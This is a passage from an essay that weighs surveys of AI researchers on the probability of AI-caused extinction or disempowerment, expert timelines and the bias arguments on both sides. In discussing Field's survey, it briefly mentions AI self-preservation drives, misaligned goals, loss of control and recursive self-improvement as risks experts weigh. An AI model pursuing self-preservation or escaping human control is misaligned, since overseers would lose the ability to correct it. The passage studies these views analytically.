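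Such arguments are also hard to limit to their intended targets. Kahane points out that philosophers use evolution to debunk particular moral beliefs while keeping others, although a parallel argument would undermine all of them. If showing that people pick up their views on AI from colleagues were enough to discredit those views, it would also discredit the sceptics' views and most other opinions. The philosophical paper *The Archimedean Urge* describes a divide between people who want to trace the origins of everything and people who think we can learn nothing from origins. Vavova's principle avoids both extremes by requiring evidence of error in the particular case.

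### How much an interested warning is worth

The origins of a belief matter most when a listener has to take someone's word for it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger from AI is real. An expert with nothing at stake would warn about it 60 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. Out of 1,000 such situations, the danger is real in 100, and the expert warns in 60 of them. It is not real in the other 900, and the expert warns in 90 of those. That makes 150 warnings, of which 60 are correct, so a listener who hears one should raise her estimate from 10 to 40 per cent.

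Suppose instead that the expert benefits from people's fear, and would warn with a probability of 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. In 1,000 cases, he would give 90 correct warnings and 540 false ones, so about 14 per cent of his warnings would be correct. His warning is now much weaker evidence, but it still raises the listener's estimate slightly from 10 per cent. If he would warn in every case, her estimate would stay at 10 per cent. It would fall below that only if he were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was.

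The same method works for an expert who benefits when people are not worried, such as the head of a company that would lose sales to regulation. The table's figures for how often each expert warns are invented for illustration, and the starting estimate is 10 per cent throughout.

| Expert | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
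| Has nothing at stake | 60% | 10% | 40.0% | 4.7% |
| Gains from fear | 90% | 60% | 14.3% | 2.7% |
| Gains from calm | 30% | 2% | 62.5% | 7.4% |

People's statements are most informative when they go against their own interest. If an expert benefits from the public staying calm, his warning raises a listener's estimate of the risk more than a neutral expert's would, while his reassurance hardly lowers it. If an expert benefits from public fear but gives no warning, his silence is more reassuring than a neutral expert's.

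The number of people giving the warning also matters. With these figures, five experts who all gain from fear but reached their views separately would raise the estimate to about 46 per cent, slightly more than one neutral expert would. If four of them were only repeating the fifth, the estimate would stay at 14 per cent.

Critics and believers will disagree about what to put in the table. Someone who thinks Amodei is lying would make his two probabilities of warning equal, while someone who thinks he is honest but biased would make them different. The starting estimate can matter more than these probabilities. A sceptic who begins at 0.1 per cent would move only to about 0.6 per cent after the neutral expert's warning, and to 0.15 per cent after the warning from the expert who gains from fear. Much of his disagreement with the believer would be about how likely the danger was before anyone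 spoke, which information about the speakers would not resolve.

### Looking at interests when one can't check the argument

In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. She often can't follow the technical dispute, but she can see which expert answers objections and which avoids them, what other experts think, what qualifications each has, and how often each has been right. She can also look at their interests. If only one of them has a reason to lie, she may reasonably trust the other more.

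Goldman's listener doesn't commit the genetic fallacy, because she uses a witness's interests to decide how far to trust the witness, not whether an argument is valid. An AI researcher who can check the argument has much less excuse for relying on interests. Goldman also warned that a whole field can share a bias, which a layperson will find hard to detect because the experts she would consult for a second opinion have it too. People who distrust AI companies and people who distrust the AI safety community both think they have found such a bias.

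The listener must also treat both sides alike. If she discounts a warning because the speaker owns shares in an AI company, she should also discount a reassurance from someone whose shares would fall if people became afraid. If she attributes the believers' views to the influence of their friends, she should consider how friends influence the sceptics and herself. The discounts can differ, because one speaker may have much more at stake or a better record of admitting mistakes. But she has to work them out by the same method, preferably before she knows which side they will favour.

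Suppose she does this with two experts, one who warns and gains from fear, and one who reassures and gains from calm. If they formed their views separately, the figures in the table would put her estimate at about 11 per cent, almost exactly where it began. She would learn more from people with no stake in the answer.

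## What AI researchers say when surveyed

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish AI research about what they expect it to lead to. Its surveys are the best evidence of how common the disputed beliefs are among the specialists Brooks and Calo had in mind. The latest round ran in December 2024, but the results did not appear until September 2026. A team led by Katja Grace wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five major conferences or in a leading journal. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, 2,052 people replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

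### A risk that many take seriously and few expect

Grace's team asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Some respondents got a slightly different version of the question. Of the 1,489 people who answered any version, 51 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

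Few of these people think catastrophe is the likely result. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the median answer to the same question in 2023 was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. About one researcher in twenty gave 70 per cent or more, and at least as many gave zero. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose answers mostly fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The models probably repeat an average of what people have written, and Kauk warns that their answers may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

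Many of the researchers who see a serious risk are optimists overall. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68 per cent thought that machines able to outdo people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years.

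This may be why researchers who acknowledge the risk disagree about what to do. In the 2024 round, 72 per cent wanted more AI safety research. But when asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5 to 9 per cent.

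It is also unclear which catastrophe the respondents had in mind. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, Grace explains that the team included disempowerment to cover outcomes that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability belongs to extinction, and that the share may be low, since some respondents commented on other disasters. People who quote the result often leave out disempowerment. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". A researcher who expects a gradual loss of power like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe could have answered 10 per cent while giving extinction almost no chance.

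### Four rounds in eight years

The questions have barely changed since the surveys began, so the rounds can be compared. The 2016 median in the table comes from a question about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example, while the later medians come from the question about extinction or disempowerment. The last column gives the year by which respondents saw an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

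| Round | Respondents | Median probability of catastrophe | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The median probability doubled between 2023 and 2024, but this could happen even if very few people changed their minds. People tend to give round numbers when they estimate probabilities, so a median tends to stay at 5 per cent for years and then jump to 10. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, depending on the question. The median jumps once that share passes half. The mean answer to the general question rose by only about two percentage points.

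The dates moved much further. In 2016 respondents thought high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 they thought it was 18 years away. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. These dates depend heavily on wording. In 2024, respondents who were asked instead when machines could take over every occupation said 2098, which is 56 years later. High-level machine intelligence means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such machines could presumably do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. Grace's team doesn't know why the gap is so large. It assigns question versions at random, so the two groups of respondents can't have differed much.

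Other surveys also find that researchers expect human-level AI but disagree about when it will arrive. Tech Brew (2025) reported one in which 51 per cent of researchers said that AI research would inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence and 24 per cent disagreed. The question gave no time limit, so it has the same weakness as Etzioni's poll.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. A survey that opened in April 2026 asked them when general intelligence would arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100. It defined general intelligence as AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters.

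The same panel predicted when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. If enthusiasm for their field were inflating the experts' forecasts, we would expect their dates to be earlier than those of professional forecasters outside it, but on this question they were later. The median expert on the panel also expects much less progress than the heads of the leading companies do, according to Portfolio.

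None of these questions tests belief in an intelligence explosion, because machines could reach human level and then improve slowly. AI Impacts asks about that separately. Respondents read an argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. They then say how likely the argument is to be broadly correct. In the 2016 round, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the answers were:

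| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Researchers in 2016 therefore leaned towards doubt, but only about a quarter of them dismissed the argument. Someone can agree with it without expecting an intelligence explosion, because it applies only if AI already does nearly all the research.

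A more recent but much smaller survey, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, suggests that the idea has become more concrete. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. It defined recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. Of the respondents, 26.2 per cent thought this already existed and 21.4 per cent expected it within two years. Another 35 per cent thought it would take between three and 25 years, and 2.9 per cent thought it would never happen.

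Some of those who said it already exists may have been thinking of models that write much of the code for their successors, but that falls far short of an explosion. In the same survey, 22.3 per cent said artificial general intelligence exists now, while 52.4 per cent said reaching it needs a fundamental breakthrough. Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 respondents at random, its percentages could easily be ten points too high or too low.

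### Why another survey found 3 per cent

In a survey published in 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London received responses from about 4,260 AI researchers. When asked an open question about their concerns, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main one. This is compatible with the 51 per cent from AI Impacts, despite the apparent contradiction, because naming a main concern is different from estimating a probability.

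The 3 per cent includes only researchers who thought of existential risk unprompted and ranked it above everything else. A researcher who sees deepfakes fooling people now might well write "deepfakes", even if she also gives catastrophe a 10 per cent chance at some unknown date. She would count as unconcerned in this survey but as concerned in the other.

The 2024 AI Impacts survey shows the same pattern within a single group of people. Respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. For false information such as deepfakes, 83 per cent chose substantial or extreme concern, and for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, 77 per cent did. Between 69 and 72 per cent did for growing inequality, authoritarian control of populations, and dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Powerful AI with badly specified goals came well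 below the others, but 46 per cent still thought it deserved at least substantial concern.

Cybernews also asked the same people to pick the greatest risk of the next ten years. Misuse by people was chosen by 37.9 per cent, structural effects such as concentrated power by 28.2 per cent, and misaligned AI, whose goals differ from its designers', by 20.4 per cent. Yet 63.7 per cent thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that more than four in ten gave at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century.

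| Task for the respondent | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name a main concern in your own words | O'Donovan and colleagues | 3% named existential risk |
| Pick the greatest risk of the next ten years | Cybernews | 20.4% picked misaligned AI |
| Rate how much concern a scenario deserves | AI Impacts, 2024 | 46% said substantial or extreme concern about powerful AI with badly specified goals |
| Estimate the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | AI Impacts, 2024 | 51% gave at least 10% |
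| Judge whether self-improving AI could be a major risk within five years | Cybernews | 63.7% said very or somewhat plausible |

Both the samples and the questions differ, so the table can't show exactly how much the wording affects the answers. But the two Cybernews rows come from the same sample, and the higher figure is three times the lower one.

Experts' answers also vary widely when a survey makes them choose among risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from a list of 24, the three risks that worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8 per cent of the experts, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected for each risk if everyone had chosen at random. A low figure doesn't show that experts think a risk is negligible, because each could choose only three. The question also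 didn't cover fears of a catastrophe after 2030.

Researchers' probability estimates seem to depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts used three versions of its question. One asked about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances, one limited this to the next 100 years, and one asked only about cases caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The medians were 5, 5 and 10 per cent. A catastrophe from loss of control is one kind of AI catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than the whole category. Mentioning a specific cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine. According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, a separate survey of AI researchers by Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2 per cent on a similar question.

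A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect. They told one group of respondents about some unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way. If AI researchers answer as those respondents did, a stated 5 per cent might mean only "unlikely".

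Grace doubts it. She argues that a researcher whose real estimate is 0.0001 per cent and who feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also points out that many people gave 10 per cent or far more, and they can hardly all have meant a tiny number. To her knowledge, the effect has appeared only once. Her argument is a good answer to the worry about rounding, but a weaker one to the worry that people with no settled estimate take their cue from the scale in front of them. To them, 5 per cent is low on a scale of 100 but enormous next to the risk from lightning. Until someone tries the lightning version on AI researchers, their answers establish at most that many of them don't regard the risk as practically zero when asked for a percentage.

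### Whether the worried were likelier to answer

In 2023, 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted took its survey, and in 2024, 10 per cent did. Critics suspect non-response bias, with people who worry about AI being more likely to take part. Grace answers that low rates are normal for a survey of this size. She cites a 2003 analysis that predicts a rate of about 10 per cent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and notes that O'Donovan and colleagues got 4 per cent. The response rates are respectable by comparison, but they don't show that the people who didn't reply agree with those who did.

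If only a third of the invited researchers would give catastrophe at least a 10 per cent chance, they must have replied about twice as often as everyone else (roughly 15 per cent compared with 7 per cent) to make up 51 per cent of the answers. That much bias is quite possible. If the true share were a fifth, they must have replied about four times as often (roughly 25 per cent compared with 6 per cent), which is harder to believe if the invitees didn't know what the survey was about.

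Most recipients probably didn't know the survey would ask about risk when they opened it. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. People could look at three pages of questions before they had to answer any, and only the third page mentioned extinction. About 15 per cent of those who looked left without answering. Some recipients may have recognised Grace's name or her institution. In 2022 she tried invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and each combination got a response rate of 8 or 9 per cent before reminders. She was trying to raise the response rate and changed other things at the same time, so she doesn't claim this was a careful experiment.

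About 95 per cent of those who answered any question in the 2023 survey reached the end, and on average 96 per cent of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Only about a quarter of respondents answered the question about extinction within 100 years, because the team had randomly given the others a different version. Some critics wrongly concluded that the others had skipped the question.

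AI Impacts also compared the people who answered with those who didn't. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People with first degrees from Asia also replied less often, and those who did reply gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the result. These comparisons are reassuring about sex and region, but they don't show whether people who answered held different opinions from people of the same sex and country who didn't.

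Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median in 2023 was still 5 per cent. Such people are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on the survey out of a passion for AI safety, which largely rules out the theory that campaigners produced the result.

But sceptics may also have stayed away, and removing enthusiasts from the sample doesn't correct for that. A researcher who thinks talk of extinction is silly might recognise this kind of survey and delete the email. In 2024 the team asked people who declined the survey to explain why. Only 12 answered, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent what such research leads to, such as calls to slow AI down. A tiny informal poll suggested to Grace that about 10 per cent of non-respondents might have stayed away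 because of their opinions. She thinks this is unlikely, and that the effect would be small in any case.

Her figure can be used to test the 2024 results. If 10 per cent of the people who didn't reply were sceptics who would have answered zero, and the others resembled those who replied, the sceptics would be about 9 per cent of all the researchers invited. The share who put the risk at 10 per cent or more would fall from 51 to about 46 per cent. As Grace says, that is a small change, but it would push the median below 10 per cent, probably back to 5. The claim that nearly half of researchers see a substantial risk is therefore much safer than the claim that the median is 10 per cent.

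Other critics object that AI Impacts gets money from people who worry about AI, so it might want to please them with alarming results. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to flatter anyone. She adds that much of the funding goes on paying about 2,000 respondents $50 each to reduce non-response bias, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it. Her account of her own motives isn't independent evidence. The better defence is that she publishes the exact questions, and AI Impacts has released a reanalysis of the 2023 round with open-source code. A funder could still influence which questions the team asks, as Ahmed and her colleagues suspect happens with prize competitions.

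Another objection is that nobody, expert or not, has a sound method for estimating the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. Grace largely accepts this and calls the answers rough guesses, but she thinks they are worth collecting because people have often said that nobody who works in AI is worried about it. The guesses don't have to be accurate to test that claim. Brooks said in 2017 that the people who gave such warnings didn't work in AI, but in the 2016 round the median researcher had already given an extremely bad outcome a 5 per cent chance. The surveys refute his claim about who is worried, though they can't settle whether the worry is justified.

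### Researchers the surveys miss

These surveys include few of the people who build the most capable models. Grace's team acknowledges that staff at the frontier companies are probably under-represented, because it finds researchers' addresses through conferences where these companies publish less and less. The results therefore mostly reflect the views of researchers at universities and other companies, who may know less about the newest systems.

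Surveys that included the missing staff would probably find stronger belief in an intelligence explosion. In the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers from universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those from frontier companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the AI systems that are best at coding and research for their own use. If that happens, surveys of published authors will become a poorer guide to what the people building these systems know.

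It is harder to say how the missing staff would change the figures on catastrophe. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit concerned about AI risk, released video interviews with 12 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. According to SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent, which he called absurdly high. Palisade says the group isn't representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews therefore show that some insiders are very worried, but not how many.

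Surveys of self-selected groups can give extreme results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before it began. The median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers in 2023. The later date or altered wording may explain some of the difference, but people who are worried about AI are also more likely to attend an event about it.

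An average can also hide the view that the risk can't be estimated, because a survey that accepts only numbers leaves people with that view to guess or not answer. In November 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg, put the risk at between 60 and 80 per cent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group said too little was known to make an estimate.

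Leaders of the AI safety field are more worried than other researchers. In a February 2026 survey, 59 of the people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25 per cent, and a mean of 34 per cent, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They agreed to have their answers published, and people with more moderate views may have been less likely to attend the summit or to reply. The gap between them and other researchers is probably somewhat wider than the difference between the medians, because AI Impacts' general question has no time limit and so covers more possible catastrophes.

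Even so, 26 per cent of the researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, or nearly 390 people, gave a probability of at least 25 per cent, the safety leaders' median. Most of them probably do not work on AI safety. In 2023 only 10.3 per cent of respondents said that smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, and Grace treats this as an upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. If the share was similar in 2024, those people would make up less than half of the 390 even if all of them gave 25 per cent or more. The others may still have got the idea from the AI safety community, for example by reading Bostrom or hearing Hinton on the radio.

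## Whether better-informed people are more or less concerned

Many AI researchers agree with Brooks that people fear AI because they misunderstand it. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55 per cent of the 671 respondents who saw the question said that concerns about future risks from AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 58 per cent of researchers in the same survey put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at 5 per cent or more, so some probably shared the concerns to a degree while attributing them largely to misunderstanding.

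If Brooks is right, experts who know more about machine learning should worry less, and if Yampolskiy is right about the sceptics, experts who know the AI safety literature should worry more. Both patterns could hold, since they concern different kinds of knowledge.

### A survey of what experts know

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found some sign of both patterns. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and a group of AI safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge. About 10 per cent replied.

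Respondents rated how well they knew eight concepts, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four came from machine learning, ranging from machine-learning algorithms in general to Markov random fields, a specialised way of modelling how variables depend on each other. The other four came from AI safety:

- The alignment problem, which Gates had also asked researchers about.
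- Scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.
- Instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Gates's coffee-fetching machine is an example.
- Coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

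Respondents then said how much they agreed with nine statements, which Field had based on objections that came up in 42 of Gates's interviews. The table shows seven of the statements. Its last three columns give average answers on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
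| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
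| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field concludes that experts see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Those who see it as a tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off and that others exaggerate the risk. Those who see it as an agent expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. The experts who saw AI as a tool knew less about AI safety.

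The two camps are less distinct than this suggests. If 77 per cent think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent think the risks are overstated, at least a fifth must agree with both. Someone who thinks the danger is real but smaller than Yudkowsky says could sensibly do so. Field identified the camps from correlations between answers, and the same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly from very relaxed to very worried.

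The main evidence about ignorance is a correlation of −0.23 between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated, which means that people who knew the term better were somewhat less dismissive. Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but a correlation of this size is weak. Its square is about 0.05, so even if familiarity affected opinion, it would account for roughly 5 per cent of the variation. With around 100 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.4.

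Field also writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21 per cent is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Another 16 per cent knew a little about it, so at least 37 per cent had heard of it. The true figure is probably higher, because the remaining 63 per cent includes both those who had never heard of the term and those who had only heard of it.

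Knowing the term is also a poor measure of knowing the idea. About half of the respondents thought advanced AI would develop self-preservation drives, so some of them must have accepted much of the idea without knowing its name. The names come from the AI safety community. Only 8 per cent recognised "coherent extrapolated volition" with any confidence, and they had probably spent time in that community.

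### How a few safety researchers could produce the link

Field could have found this correlation even if knowing the safety literature had no effect on anyone's opinion. Safety researchers know the literature's vocabulary and also worry more than other people, so including even a few of them in a larger group of less informed, less worried people would make knowledge and worry correlate.

Field reports occupations only as percentages, but these fit one set of whole numbers very well: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others, 86 people in all. The safety researchers' average answers in the table match totals divided by seven (1.57 is 11 divided by 7, for example), so only seven of them seem to have rated the statements. These counts are inferred from rounded figures, but if they are right, all the survey's findings about safety researchers come from seven or eight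 people, most of them from the fellowship that funded the study.

Safety researchers were only 9.3 per cent of those who gave an occupation, but their answers were different enough that they could have affected the overall results. They averaged 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. The average for the whole sample was 3.13, so everyone else must have averaged about 3.29. The gap of 1.72 points is larger than the standard deviation of 1.19, which measures how widely the answers were spread.

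Field doesn't give the matching figures for familiarity with instrumental convergence. On a scale from 0 to 4, it is reasonable to assume that safety researchers were 2.5 points ahead of the others, and that the standard deviation was 1.2. The correlation that the difference between the groups would produce by itself is then the share of safety researchers, times the share of everyone else, times the two gaps, divided by the two standard deviations:

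0.093 × 0.907 × 1.72 × 2.5 ÷ (1.19 × 1.2) ≈ 0.25

The correlation is negative because the group that knew more agreed less. The difference between safety researchers and everyone else could produce a correlation of about −0.25 even if familiarity and agreement were unrelated within each group. Field found −0.23. If the two groups differed in familiarity by only 2 points, the result would be about −0.20, still most of the correlation Field found.

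This doesn't rule out a link among other researchers. Field also found that 15 per cent of those who knew scalable oversight well thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of those who knew it less well. If about 20 people were in the first group, three agreed. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their answers add up to only nine. Without the safety researchers, three out of 13 people would have agreed, or 23 per cent, which is still well below 41. But with 13 people, one different answer would move the figure by nearly eight points.

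Field could settle much of this by calculating the correlation for the academics alone. If it stayed near −0.23, the survey would support the idea that ordinary researchers who read more about AI safety also tend to worry more about AI. It wouldn't show whether the reading or the worry came first.

The evidence for the opposite charge, that believers don't understand the technology, is no better. Safety researchers were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning concepts, especially the difficult ones, such as Markov random fields. But 41 per cent of the whole sample knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, and training a language model doesn't require them. Everyone in the sample had some familiarity with machine-learning algorithms in general.

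A more important technical difference is that safety researchers were much more likely to think existing methods could produce AGI. LeCun would call that a misjudgement of what current systems can do. He may be right, but a familiarity test can't show that, because the disagreement is about what the methods will achieve later.

### Five minutes of reading

Correlations can't show whether learning about AI risk changes people's minds, so Field also ran a small experiment. Each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. One passage was by Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, one was from an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies, and one was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of how AI might develop in the near future. The fourth, which served as the baseline, was a WIRED article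 about preventing misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

Concern rose slightly after respondents read the passages, but the increase could have been due to chance. The passages had similar effects, though respondents found Russell's the most convincing. Field suggests that people may be defensive or find it hard to revise their beliefs.

Only 87 people reached the experiment's final part, about 22 for each passage, so it could have detected only a large change. Five minutes of reading is also a weak test for people who work in the field, many of whom already had an opinion. About half of the researchers Gates interviewed reported a lasting effect, perhaps because a conversation let them raise objections and get answers.

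Respondents' written comments show what they were objecting to. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the belief that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in films. Dafoe and Russell would agree that this is a misconception, so this respondent did not address the argument they make. Another complained that a passage's argument was to "extrapolate naively from a graph/set of datapoints", and pointed out that Moore's law, followed far enough, would require impossibly small transistors. This respondent understood the argument and rejected one of its steps, much as Brooks did with his iPod example.

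### Researchers who had already thought about it

AI Impacts surveyed a much larger sample. Grace noted, in defending its 2023 survey, that researchers who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 per cent median as the whole sample. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives a median of 9 per cent for those who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal".

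"A lot" meant having thought enough about the subject to have one's own views, and "a great deal" meant having had a particular interest in it. The 9 per cent covers both groups, so there is no separate figure for the researchers who had thought about it most.

The same paper contains a more dramatic comparison, which readers should treat with caution because two of the paper's tables conflict. In one, 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot or a great deal gave extremely bad outcomes a chance above 10 per cent, compared with 34 per cent of those who had thought little. The other puts the median for extremely bad outcomes at 5 per cent in both groups, which is impossible if 71 per cent of one group answered above 10 per cent.

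The 71 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with the full sample. It would mean that about 790 of the 1,113 researchers who had thought most gave at least 10 per cent. About 211 of those who had thought least also did, so these two groups would account for nearly all of the roughly 1,030 people in the whole survey who gave at least 10 per cent. That would leave almost none among the hundreds who had thought a moderate amount, which is very unlikely. The same table's figures for extremely good outcomes also contradict the published medians, so the table probably contains an error.

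The difference between 5 and 9 per cent is more believable, and it counts against the idea that people stop worrying once they think about the subject properly. But the paper warns that people may think about AI risk because they are already concerned. Thinking more about the subject also doesn't necessarily mean knowing more about it, since a researcher could spend years imagining what superhuman machines might do and learn very little about how they would work.

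Experience in the field is a better measure of technical knowledge, and it shows a small pattern in the direction Brooks would expect. The next table shows how many researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| More than 5 years in their current field | 54.4% |
| More than 10 years | 51.4% |
| More than 20 years | 48.0% |
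| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |

Nearly half of the people with 20 years' experience still saw a real risk, and the most cited researchers answered much like everyone else. The decline in concern with experience may come from knowledge or from age. People who have worked in AI since before 2003 have seen many confident predictions fail, and may have learned to doubt the next one even if it is better founded.

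In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), by contrast, students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely than others to agree with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40 per cent of all the undergraduates surveyed agreed, and a difference as large as the one between the two groups would arise by chance only about once in 200 surveys. This counts against the idea that understanding AI makes people less concerned. However, students choose their classes, and those who already think AI will change the world have more reason to take one on AI.

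None of these groups fits the claim that technical knowledge removes the worry. The differences are small and point in different directions, so they don't suggest that knowledge produces it either.

### When both sides know the arguments

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together people who disagree about AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether scientific research does more good than harm, describes the tournament. About 170 people took part, half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biology. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament's 59 questions.

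Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of their own type, and then in mixed groups. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast more accurately, which gave participants a reason to share what they knew and to listen.

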